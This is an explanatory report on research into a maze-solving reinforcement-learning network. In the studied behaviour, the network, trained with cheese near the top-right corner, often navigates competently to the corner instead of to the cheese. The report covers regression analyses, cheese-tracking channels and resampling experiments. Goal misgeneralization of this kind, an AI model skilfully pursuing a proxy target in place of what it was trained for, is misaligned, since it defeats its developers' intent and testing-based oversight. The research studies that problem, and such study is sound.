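# Coexisting goals in a maze-solving neural network

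## The maze agent and how it was trained

The maze agent is a small neural network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese in a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe its training in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze, and by the end the network found it in nearly every episode (one attempt at one maze). When researchers then placed the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some new mazes, but in others it passed the turning that led to the cheese and continued towards the corner, navigating the maze as skilfully as before.

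In 2023 a team led by Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), examined the network's internals to find out why. The team published its first results in March as a long post, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, and in October as a paper, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The work bears on the general question of which goal training produces when several goals would have earned the same reward. One answer is that training produces the simplest of them. Another, called shard theory, is that a trained agent acquires several goals, each active in different situations.

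### From pixels to moves

A neural network is a series of arithmetic steps called layers. This network's first layer takes in the pixel colours of a picture of the maze as numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next, and the last layer produces the output. The multipliers are called parameters, and this network has about 3.5 million of them. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it produces are activations. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations vary with the picture, and an experimenter can overwrite them during a forward pass without retraining the network. Turner's team did this in most of its experiments.

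A policy network outputs a probability for each action an agent can take. The maze agent has five actions: a step up, down, left or right, and staying put. The last layer has fifteen outputs because Langosco and colleagues used one design for several games. Seven of the fifteen do nothing in a maze, and Turner and colleagues added up the outputs that have the same effect. A program picks one action at random according to these probabilities, the game moves the mouse and draws a new picture, and the next forward pass begins. The network has no memory and receives only the current picture, so it has to work out any plan again at each step.

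The network learned through reinforcement learning, without being shown correct routes. In this method, a program lets the agent act, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to reward more probable. Here the agent received a reward of +10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode, and nothing otherwise. The reward is never an input to the network and affects the agent only through these adjustments. They strengthen any habit that brings the mouse to the cheese during training, regardless of where that habit would lead in a different maze.

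Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gives the network a second output beside the action probabilities, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. After a batch of play, PPO compares the results with that estimate. It raises the probability of actions that led to better results than estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to worse. To keep each round of changes small, PPO stops pushing an action's probability once it has moved by a set fraction of its earlier value, about a fifth in this case. Langosco and colleagues also discounted later reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese a hundred steps away counts for about 90 per cent as much as cheese within immediate reach. This mildly encourages the agent to take short routes, measured in steps rather than straight-line distance to the cheese.

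### The mazes

The game belongs to Procgen, a suite of video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent that merely memorised a few of them would do badly on the rest. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and solid wall pads the smaller ones to 25 × 25. The mouse always starts at the bottom left of the open part.

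The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells and removes walls at random. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a study that uses mazes to test a different kind of AI model, explains that the algorithm removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. Each removal therefore joins two separate regions, so the finished maze has no loops. Every open square can be reached, and there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. Unless the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, the paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner run together and then split at one square, called the decision square. Experimenters can tell from the agent's turn there whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner.

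The network receives a coarse colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, in which each maze square is about two and a half pixels wide. The image shows the whole maze at every step, including the cheese, so an agent that walks past the cheese does so with the cheese in view. The agent also has enough time in most mazes. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), which uses the same game, gives the limit as 500 steps per episode.

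### Layers and channels

Most of the network consists of convolutional layers. Each one slides a small grid of multipliers across the image and records the result at each position. The multipliers stay the same, so the layer responds to a pattern, such as a patch of yellow, in the same way wherever it appears. The results form a new grid, called a channel, and a layer with many sets of multipliers produces many channels. Each place in a channel corresponds to a place in the maze, so one can lay the channel over a picture of the maze and see where the numbers are high.

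The network has fifteen convolutional layers in three large blocks. Langosco and colleagues took the design from IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement learning system, but left out the parts that gave it a memory. Each large block starts with one convolution, then halves the grid's width and height by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Two smaller residual blocks follow, with two convolutions each. A residual block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so information can pass through unchanged.

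Turner's team worked mostly with the activations about halfway through the network, after the first residual block of the second large block. At that point, the 64 × 64 image has become 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Each activation corresponds to a patch of maze roughly one and a half squares across. The patches do not line up with the squares, which makes it slightly harder to target a particular square.

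Each convolution passes information only a short distance. Halfway through the network, Turner and colleagues note, a pixel in one corner of the image can affect only the activations in that part of the grid. Information from the whole maze can combine freely only in the last few layers, which connect every number to every other and feed the action probabilities and the reward estimate.

### A deliberate ambiguity

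Langosco and colleagues wanted to deliberately produce goal misgeneralization, a kind of failure that AI safety researchers had until then discussed mostly in theory. The training distribution is the range of situations an agent is trained on, and the test distribution is the range it is later tried in. When the two differ, agents often just become incompetent, bumping into walls or standing still. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent in the new situations but pursues something other than what it was trained to reach. This worried Langosco and colleagues more, because an agent that is good at pursuing the wrong thing can do harm that an incompetent one cannot.

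The researchers named two conditions that must hold before an agent can learn a robust skill but use it to pursue an unintended goal. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn the skill, and there must be a proxy, another target that coincides with the intended one in training but not later. The standard maze game meets only the first condition, because it places the cheese at random, so location doesn't predict reward. Following a proposal by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, the researchers therefore fixed the cheese in the top-right corner, so that "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" described the same behaviour in every training maze. They trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. When they then tested it with the cheese at random positions, the agent ignored the cheese and went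 to the corner.

To call this a wrong goal, and not just a wrong movement, one needs some test of whether behaviour is goal-directed at all. Langosco and colleagues proposed one. Take the path τ that an agent followed. Calculate how probable that path would be for an agent pursuing a reward R, and average over all the rewards one considers possible, weighting each by its prior probability η(R):

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

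The next step is to calculate the corresponding average p_dev(τ) for "devices", rules that map what they observe to a movement without pursuing a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). The test worked as intended in a bare 20 × 20 grid. It gave paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and gave a probability of 0.07 to the paths of a policy that had only memorised one route and otherwise wandered at random. But the researchers constructed those paths by hand, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The description of the maze network as "heading for the corner" rests on watching where the mouse goes.

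The corner was one of several proxies the researchers tried. In a platform game called CoinRun, they trained an agent with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agent's actions also didn't match its reward estimate, which was highest at the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept running through it in all 114 trials. In a second maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape. Another agent trained where keys were scarce and chests plentiful, and was rewarded only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it went on collecting keys it had no use for.

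### From one square to a 5 × 5 region

The result with the fixed corner is perhaps unsurprising, because a proxy that matches the reward perfectly gives the agent no reason to prefer the cheese. Langosco and colleagues therefore gradually weakened the match by training fifteen maze networks. The first was trained with the cheese in the top-right corner square, the second with the cheese placed at random within the top-right 2 × 2 squares, and so on up to 15 × 15. The width of this training region is called n. All fifteen networks have the same architecture.

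For n = 1, the cheese was always in the top right corner. The network therefore only had to learn to reach that corner, and training never penalised it for ignoring the cheese.

Walking to the top-right corner and stopping there no longer suffices when n = 5, the setting for the network at the centre of this report. The region has 25 squares, some of them wall, and the cheese may lie on any open one. A mouse that follows this policy collects the cheese only if it lies in the corner or on the way, and otherwise earns nothing. The trained network finds the cheese in nearly every episode, so it must respond to the cheese itself, at least once the mouse is close. It may not need to do so from far away. The cheese is never more than four squares from the corner in either direction, and Mini and colleagues remark that the paths to the cheese and to the corner therefore probably fork only a few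 steps from the cheese. In most training mazes, heading for the top right first and for the cheese at the end would do nearly as well as heading for the cheese from the start. In the smallest mazes, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, the region covers the entire maze, so there the network did encounter cheese at any distance from the corner.

Langosco and colleagues plot average reward against region size. Only the cheese earns reward, so the curve in effect shows how often the mouse reaches it. On mazes with the cheese at random positions, the mouse reaches it more often as the region grows. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the agents went on using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues later reran the saved networks and found that those with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares at all. The n = 5 network missed the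 cheese in about 29 per cent of the test mazes that forced a choice between cheese and corner.

Too little training probably doesn't explain those misses. Ulisse Mini, a member of Turner's team, trained a new network in the same way, and its average reward quickly rose to the maximum of 10 and stayed there. More training would therefore barely improve such a network's reward on the mazes it trained on.

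### What Turner's team wanted to know

The 2023 project grew out of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. Turner mentored Mini and Peli Grietzer, and the independent researchers Monte MacDiarmid and David Udell helped with code and writing. Mrinank Sharma and Austin Meek joined for the paper.

Developers mostly judge an AI system by how it behaves on a set of test inputs, but Mini and colleagues point out that a system can pass such tests and still pursue an unintended goal once it is in use. They wanted to find the goals inside a network because this might let them predict what it would do in situations nobody has tried. The n = 5 network suited this purpose because its goal misgeneralization was already documented. It was also large enough to be hard to understand, while its behavior, moving a mouse through a maze, was easy to follow.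 It was the first network they looked at, and the only one at the time of the March post, so what they found inside it is evidence about one network from one training run.

Turner and his mentees had expectations based on shard theory, and they wrote down predictions as they worked. Before releasing any results, they also invited outsiders to predict them. In one question, they asked readers to divide their confidence among three possibilities: that the network plans towards a single objective, that it has several goals which different situations activate, or that it has something stranger than either.

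## Evidence from behaviour that the agent pursues more than one goal

An observer who sees only the mouse's moves has to infer its goal from where it goes. Langosco and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for the target an agent actually heads for, as opposed to the intended objective, which here is the cheese. Their first maze agent always went to the corner, so it had a single behavioural objective. The n = 5 network heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. In purely behavioural terms, pursuing two goals means that the network can reach either target and that its target differs from maze to maze.

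The difference might be due to chance. Each move is a random draw, so the mouse could have the same 71 per cent chance of choosing the cheese at every fork, whatever the maze looks like. Over many mazes it would reach both targets, but the layout would not help predict which one it reached in a particular maze. If the chance of cheese instead varies from maze to maze, someone who knows the layout can predict the outcome better than someone who knows only the overall rate. Mini and colleagues therefore test whether features of the maze predict where the mouse goes. If they do, the choice depends on the situation.

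A network could pass this test without storing two separate goals, because a single preference based on enough features of the maze might produce the same choices. The test can rule out random choice with fixed odds, and it can identify which features of the maze affect the network's choices.

### Selecting the mazes

Mini and colleagues generated 10,000 random mazes, ran the agent once in each, and recorded whether it reached the cheese. They then discarded every maze without a decision square, because in those mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent would reach it whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner.

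They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, because they wanted to see what the network would do in unfamiliar mazes. It had trained on mazes like these, in which the two targets nearly coincide. After both cuts, 5,239 mazes remained. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, and a useful prediction has to be more accurate than that.

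No predictor could be 100 per cent accurate. If the agent has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the cheese in some maze, even someone who knows this will guess wrong four times in ten, and one run per maze is too few to average out the luck.

### Which distances predict the choice

When the team watched videos of the mouse, it seemed more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to it or to the top-right corner. Peli Grietzer turned these impressions into eleven measurements in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). Ten were distances between the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right 5 × 5 region, measured both in a straight line and in steps along the path. The eleventh described only where the cheese lay in the picture, without reference to the corner of the particular maze.

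Grietzer first tested each measurement alone. Six of them beat the 71.4 per cent baseline, with accuracies from 73.2 to 77.5 per cent. All six were distances from the cheese to either the corner or the decision square, and the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were greater. The distances from the decision square to the corner and the position of the cheese in the picture didn't help on their own.

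Mini and colleagues base their main result on three of the six:

- C, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- S, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- L, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

They combined these by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, or coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitted formula is

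P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.355 − 1.405·C − 0.577·S − 0.516·L

The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which pushes the weight of an uninformative measurement towards zero. The team fitted the formula on 80 per cent of the mazes and tested it on the other 20 per cent, to check that it did not merely fit the quirks of its own data. They repeated this with ten random splits. On average, the formula correctly predicted 82.4 per cent of the outcomes. Always guessing "cheese" is wrong 28.6 per cent of the time and the formula 17.6 per cent, so using the three distances removes more than a third of the errors. This improvement would not be possible if the agent chose at random with the same probabilities at every fork.

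To turn the weights into probabilities, one has to know the units of the distances. The numbers fit if the distances are standardised, which means subtracting the average from each distance and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. A maze where all three distances are average then has z = 1.355, or a 79 per cent chance of cheese. Over a bell-shaped spread of mazes, the average predicted chance is roughly 71 per cent, close to how often the mouse reached the cheese. The units can't be plain maze squares, because the cheese was always at least five squares from the corner. C alone would then lower z by about 7, and the formula would give the mouse a less than 1 per cent chance of reaching the cheese in every maze.

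If the cheese lies one standard deviation farther from the corner than average, and the other two distances stay the same, then z = 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05 and the predicted chance drops from 79 to 49 per cent. If the cheese lies one standard deviation closer, the chance rises to 94 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for each distance, along with the accuracy when the team left that distance out.

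| Distance | Weight | Chance of cheese at one standard deviation above average | Accuracy without this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line (C) | −1.405 | 49% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps (S) | −0.577 | 69% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line (L) | −0.516 | 70% | 81.7% |

Mini and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the size of the weights, which can change with the choice of data and predictors. They trust the signs of the weights more.

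### Cheese near the corner

The distance from the cheese to the corner is the strongest of the three predictors, and its effect is visible without statistics in two mazes that Mini and colleagues compare in their March post. In one, the mouse makes a detour of four squares from its route to the corner to fetch the cheese. In the other, the mouse ignores the cheese, although it is only two squares off the route and also closer in a straight line. The ignored cheese lies near the start, far from the corner. An agent that weighed only the length of the detour would do the opposite.

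Monte MacDiarmid checked the relationship without relying on the formula. Using 10,000 mazes with decision squares, he plotted how often the mouse found the cheese at each horizontal and vertical distance from the corner. The mouse always found it within the 5 × 5 training region and generally found it less often farther out. The decline isn't linear, so a weighted sum of distances can only approximate it. MacDiarmid also pointed out that such a plot isn't direct evidence of causation.

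Grietzer describes the effects of closeness as fairly smooth, with no threshold at which the mouse suddenly stops going for the cheese. A later post about the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, offers an account of the choice that would fit this. In that account, some of the network's components push for the move towards the cheese in some situations and for the move towards the corner in others, and the mouse goes wherever the total push is stronger. If the push towards the cheese weakens gradually with distance, the chance of reaching the cheese will fall gradually too.

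### Why straight-line distance is surprising

Because reward is discounted, the agent has a reason to consider how many steps away the cheese is. But the mouse can't walk through walls, so cheese two squares away may be thirty steps away by the only path. For a given number of steps, the straight-line distance doesn't affect the reward. Nearby cheese is also no easier to see, since the whole maze is always in view.

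Even so, the straight-line distance L has a negative weight in a formula that already includes the number of steps S. If two pieces of cheese were the same number of steps away, the mouse would be more likely to go for the one that looks closer. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese. Before the project began, Turner had proposed looking for this effect, based on shard theory.

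The effects of S and L are hard to separate because the two distances tend to rise and fall together. Across the mazes with decision squares, their correlation is 0.886, where 1 would mean an exact linear relationship. When two predictors are this similar, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy, and may even give one of them the wrong sign. Dan Braun raised this problem in a comment on the March post, and Grietzer wrote the follow-up partly in response.

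A common measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor (VIF). To calculate it for one predictor, one works out what share R² of its variation the other predictors account for:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A value of 1 means that the predictor doesn't overlap with the others, and statisticians often treat values above 4 as a warning. The values for S and L are 4.64 and 4.66, so the uncertainty about each weight is a little more than twice what it would be without the overlap. The value for the distance from the cheese to the corner is 1.05. Overlap is therefore a reason to doubt how the regression divides the effect between steps and straight-line distance, but it hardly affects the finding about the corner.

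The accuracies in the table also show that closeness to the cheese matters, and that either measure of it can largely replace the other. Leaving out L lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 mazes out of 5,239, and leaving out S lowers it by 0.5. Leaving out both lowers it by about five points, to 77.3 per cent.

### Checking for statistical artefacts

Grietzer's main safeguard was to look for sign flips. If a distance really discourages the mouse from going to the cheese, its weight should be negative both when it is the only predictor and when others are present. A weight whose sign depends on which other predictors are included is hard to interpret.

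With all six useful distances in the formula, accuracy was 84.1 per cent, but the overlap was severe. The distance from the cheese to the top-right square and its distance to the top-right 5 × 5 region are almost the same quantity, and both had a VIF of about 108. The number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a negative weight on its own but a weight of +1.142 in this company. Taken literally, this would mean that a longer walk between cheese and corner makes the mouse keener on the cheese. Across 2,000 random splits of the data, only C, S and L kept their signs, which is why the team chose them. (The paper prints the weight of L in this larger regression as +0.523. This looks like a missing minus sign, since the paper itself describes the sign as stable and Grietzer's post gives −0.523.)

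The team also ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the predictors. The paper reports that the coefficients of the three chosen distances never changed sign, but Grietzer's earlier post mentions a few sign changes for the distance from the cheese to the corner. These may have come from subsets that included the distance to the 5 × 5 region, which is nearly the same measure. The pair of mazes and MacDiarmid's plot independently support the corner effect, so a few sign changes give little reason to doubt it.

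A more serious problem appeared when Grietzer repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Most results held, including the ranking of the predictors and the pattern of sign flips, but leaving out L no longer reduced accuracy. Grietzer called this the biggest source of doubt about the straight-line effect and described the evidence for the effect as weak. Turner added that in hindsight he would not have made it a headline result of the March post. The October paper nevertheless presents the effect without reservation in its main text and is more cautious in an appendix. The caution is justified, since it remains unclear whether the mouse responds to straight-line distance separately from steps, given the failed replication and the large overlap between the two distances.

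The team also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. This reliably made the agent less likely to turn towards the cheese. The experiment avoids a weakness of the regression, which counts whether the mouse eventually reached the cheese. A mouse that moves partly at random has more chances to go astray on a long path, so it might miss distant cheese more often even if it chose the cheese just as often at the decision square. In the edited mazes, the team measured the probability of the first step towards the cheese, which doesn't depend on later moves.

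Grietzer reports that edits that changed the distance from the cheese to the corner also had the expected effect. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance to the cheese were harder to make, and their results were mixed. None of this was a systematic experiment with a fixed number of mazes, and Grietzer calls the whole procedure non-rigorous. A statistician the team consulted knew of no rigorous method that would have been easy to apply.

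### The fourth factor in the first analysis

The March post contained an earlier version of the regression with four distances. Mini and colleagues fitted it on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. It predicted 83.3 per cent of the outcomes in mazes with decision squares, compared with 69.1 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Three of the distances, C, S and L, had negative weights. The fourth, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5 × 5 region, had a weight of +1.326. The mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner.

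The team had expected the opposite because the mouse had collected cheese only near the corner during training, so a fork near the corner should have resembled situations in which going for the cheese was rewarded. On its own, the factor had the expected negative sign. But removing it from the larger regression noticeably reduced accuracy, and the team said it was confused by this.

One reader suggested that the weight on distance to the corner is positive because, if a long walk makes the cheese less attractive, it should do the same for the corner, and the mouse should choose the cheese more often when the corner is far away. An agent with two targets would behave this way if it preferred whichever took less effort. But this doesn't explain why the weight is negative when distance to the corner is the only predictor. Grietzer later concluded that the positive weight was a statistical artefact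 and dropped the factor.

Some evidence supports that decision. When Grietzer added the number of steps from the cheese to the corner to the three chosen distances, accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, and the new predictor had a weight of +1.099. When the fourth factor from March was also added, accuracy rose only to 84.5 per cent, and the weight of the steps shrank to 0.038. The two predictors seem to carry much the same information, so the regression can put the weight on either. Something about the layout beyond C, S and L helps to predict the choice, but we can't tell from these weights what it is.

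### Runs that reach neither target

In some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. In one maze that the team often used as an example, it settles on the right-hand side, well below the top-right 5 × 5 region. Similar runs occurred in several other mazes. The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first treated these runs as exceptions. By the March post, Mini and colleagues had decided this was a mistake. They still thought the agent had some kind of top-right goal, but wrote that its goals were "richer" than getting the cheese and going to the top right.

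The regression's outcome is whether the mouse reached the cheese, so a "no" covers runs that ended in the corner as well as runs that ended elsewhere. The 82.4 per cent accuracy is therefore evidence that going for the cheese depends on the situation, but not that the corner is the only alternative. The decision square has a similar limitation, because it marks where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner. If the mouse is heading for somewhere halfway up the right-hand side, its choice may come at a different fork.

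The mouse might stop short because it has a further goal, such as moving to the right, because its pull towards the corner depends on details of the layout near the top, or because it gets stuck where opposing tendencies cancel out. Knowing only where each run ended isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The objection from unreliable behaviour

A reader of Grietzer's post objected that patterns of this kind matter only when the agent is unreliable. If the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every maze, there would be almost no failures for the distances to predict. The reader considered unreliability a narrow and artificial condition, at least for maze-solving, and expected that a slight change in training would produce an agent that found the cheese. The reader suggested placing cheese in the bottom-right corner as well as the top-right during training, or using DreamerV3,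 a more advanced reinforcement learning method in which the agent also learns a model of its environment. The reader was willing to bet at even odds that such an agent would reach the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes.

Turner disagreed that the network was too weak to be informative. A version with a quarter as many channels in each layer did just as well in training, so the full network had more capacity than it needed. Turner also expected the behaviour to survive many small changes in training. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares sometimes went to the corner, although that region covers all of many mazes. When Mini and colleagues later ran the regression on other networks from the same series, the coefficients mostly had the same signs. Turner would have been somewhat surprised if DreamerV3 had succeeded more than 90 per cent of the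 time, and very surprised if it had succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. But he thought that training with cheese on 25 squares scattered across the maze had a good chance of producing an agent that came closer to seeking cheese everywhere.

The objection is right that statistics on where the mouse ends up can reveal competing goals only if those goals often lead to different places. But the failures are still informative. The n = 5 network is reliable in mazes like those it trained on and becomes unreliable when the cheese lies elsewhere, which is where a cheese goal and a corner goal would start to conflict. When it misses the cheese, it often navigates competently to the corner, and three distances partly predict when this will happen. A network that was merely bad at mazes would be more likely to wander or get stuck at random. The objection applies more strongly to generalising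 from this network, because training with cheese all over the maze might leave no conflict to observe.

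## How the network represents the position of the cheese

The regression predicts where the mouse will go but doesn't explain how the network produces that choice. *High-level interpretability*, a 2023 post on detecting the objectives of AI systems, proposes looking inside a system for the information it uses to select actions. Some of this information must be about the target, because otherwise the system couldn't distinguish actions that lead there from actions that don't. In complex environments, some of it probably must also be about the current situation. The post gives the current location of the cheese as an example.

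This suggests two requirements for an internal goal representation. The activations must carry information about the target, and that information must affect behaviour. The first requirement isn't enough because a network can calculate things it never uses. It also isn't enough to show that behaviour depends on the activations, because a channel might respond to both cheese and walls while later layers use only its information about the walls. Removing that channel would then change the mouse's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the cheese.

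The two requirements are fairly weak, even together. The yellow pixels in the picture of the maze meet both, since they show where the cheese is and moving them often changes where the mouse goes. But the picture is not a goal. Activations that meet both requirements show how the position of the cheese affects the choice of action, but they may not explain why the mouse pursues the cheese.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

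Mini and colleagues searched for representations of the cheese's position in the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network. Even a pixel in the middle of the picture can affect only 100 of the 256 activations in a channel there. Each activation therefore depends only on what lies within roughly eight maze squares of it, which is enough to detect the cheese and the walls around it but not to compute a long route through a large maze.

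Ulisse Mini wrote an editor for changing mazes by hand, and Turner wrote a display that redraws the activations whenever the maze changes. Peli Grietzer used both tools to look through the channels that respond to cheese and noticed channel 55. Its activations are positive where the cheese is, usually around 0.6, and negative elsewhere, usually around −0.2. Moving the cheese to the left moves the positive patch to the left as well.

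Grietzer then set all the activations in channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. The team showed the effect on maps with an arrow on every open square. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of a step right minus that of a step left, and its vertical part is the probability of a step up minus that of a step down. Without channel 55, the arrows reliably pointed towards the cheese a little less strongly. Grietzer saw no other change in behaviour.

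Turner and Grietzer inspected all 128 channels by eye, without a numerical criterion, and found eleven that follow the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. This method finds channels with a clean pattern, but it could easily miss channels that mix the position of the cheese with other information, or groups of channels that represent it only in combination.

The negative values seem to matter much less than the positive ones. The next residual block begins with a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so the block can't use them. They can still bypass that block and reach the third large block, but when the team replaced all of channel 55's background values with a uniform −0.2, editing the channel steered the mouse about as well as before. Mini and colleagues suspect the negative values are "random garbage".

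Removing channel 55 has a small effect, as expected if ten other channels carry much the same information. The October paper accordingly calls the network's goal representation redundant and distributed. The eleven channels probably aren't the whole representation, since moving the real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than editing all eleven. Redundancy makes it risky to judge a component's importance by removing it, because the remaining copies can partly make up for the loss.

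However, the copies may not be interchangeable. Mini used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each activation contributes to a network's output, and found signs that later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently. In March the team wrote that it did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

### Testing the channels by resampling

Setting a channel to zero shows that the channel matters, but not which information in it matters. It can also give later layers values they rarely receive. The team therefore used resampling, which replaces activations with values the network computes for another maze. The idea comes from causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. If part of a network depends on only one feature of the input, changing everything else about the input should not change what that part contributes.

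The team's hypothesis divides the layer in two. The eleven channels affect the mouse's actions only by passing on where the cheese is in the picture. The other 117 may carry anything, including further information about the cheese. To test this, the team proceeded as follows:

1. Take a maze and compute the action probabilities with the mouse on each open square in turn.
2. Generate a second maze with different walls. In the same-cheese condition, its cheese is at the same place in the picture. In the other condition, it is somewhere else.
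3. Run the network on the second maze and store the activations of the eleven channels.
4. Run the network on the first maze again, overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values, and let the forward pass finish.
5. Compare the resulting action probabilities with the original ones.

If the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, as hypothesized, the same-cheese condition should change nothing, because the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In the other condition, the mouse should be drawn towards the place where the cheese was in the second maze. The pictures in the paper mostly fit these predictions. When the second maze had its cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that place in the first maze, although no cheese was there. When the cheese was in the bottom-right corner of the second maze, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. Real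 cheese also attracts the mouse less when it is far from the top right, so false and real cheese locations attract the mouse under much the same conditions.

Mini and colleagues tested 200 mazes to see whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40 per cent of them when the activations came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

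The 40 per cent doesn't measure the share of decisions that depend on these channels. In some mazes the mouse would have ignored the cheese anyway, and in others the false location lies in the same direction as the real one. The other 117 channels also keep their values from the original maze and may carry the true position. The 11 per cent is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which predicts zero. Mini and colleagues conclude that the eleven channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the location of the cheese.

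### The weaker result for average probabilities

The team's second measure covers every open square, not just the decision square. It uses the total variation distance between the original action probabilities p and the new ones q:

D = ½ · Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

If the mouse originally goes up with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and resampling changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, then D is 0.1, or 10 per cent. The team averaged D over the open squares of 30 mazes. As a control, it repeated the measurement with eleven random channels from the other 117.

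| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese at a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes a difference for the cheese-tracking channels and almost none for the controls, which supports the choice of channels. But the figure of 0.88 per cent would be close to zero if the eleven channels carried only the position of the cheese. It is 70 per cent as large as the figure for cheese at a random place, and larger than either figure for the controls. In the March post, Turner called the results a bit weaker than one would expect from the hypothesis, and the October paper reaches the same conclusion. The results for the post's example maze are more favourable to the hypothesis, with changes of 0.2 and 1.3 per cent, although the team notes that another resampling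 in the same maze gave a higher number in the same-cheese condition.

Mini and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that they probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on the output, so any disturbance to them has a larger effect. To check this, they compared channel 55 with a randomly chosen channel, 52. Resampling channel 55 changed the action probabilities by 0.18 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 per cent with it elsewhere. For channel 52, both figures were 0.06 per cent.

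This makes it less surprising that the cheese-tracking channels score higher than the controls, but it doesn't explain why their same-cheese figure isn't near zero. If a channel depended only on the position of the cheese, replacing its values with those from a second maze with the cheese in the same place would not change the output, however influential the channel was. Some of the difference in values may come from walls near the cheese, which can also affect these activations, and some may come from the mouse, since the team reused the values from one forward pass on the second maze for every mouse position in the first.

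The second explanation is that an average can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few decisive ones. A 13 × 13 maze has 97 open squares, so even a complete reversal at the decision square would add only about one percentage point to that maze's average. An average change of 1.26 per cent can therefore be compatible with a different choice at 40 per cent of decision squares. A reader of the March post suggested treating the mouse's moves as a Markov chain, a process in which the next position depends only on the current one. Repeatedly multiplying the table of move probabilities by itself approximates where the mouse ends up after many steps, and one can then compare these destinations before and after resampling. Changes in dead ends that the mouse never enters would then count for little.

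The random-cheese figure may also be low because, as the paper describes the procedure, each of the eleven channels received values from its own random maze. If so, the channels would have marked as many as eleven different places, and no single false location would have attracted the mouse as strongly as if all the channels had marked it.

The decision-square result is the better evidence for the central claim because it measures the choice that the hypothesis is about. Together, the two results show that the eleven channels encode the position of the cheese, and that this is part of why the mouse's choices depend on them. The stronger claim that the channels encode nothing else important is not exactly true.

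### A belief or a motivation?

The March post describes channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". One reader asked why the team didn't call it the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader pointed out that when someone moves the cheese, the obvious thing to change is the agent's model of the cheese's location, and channel 55 changes in this way.

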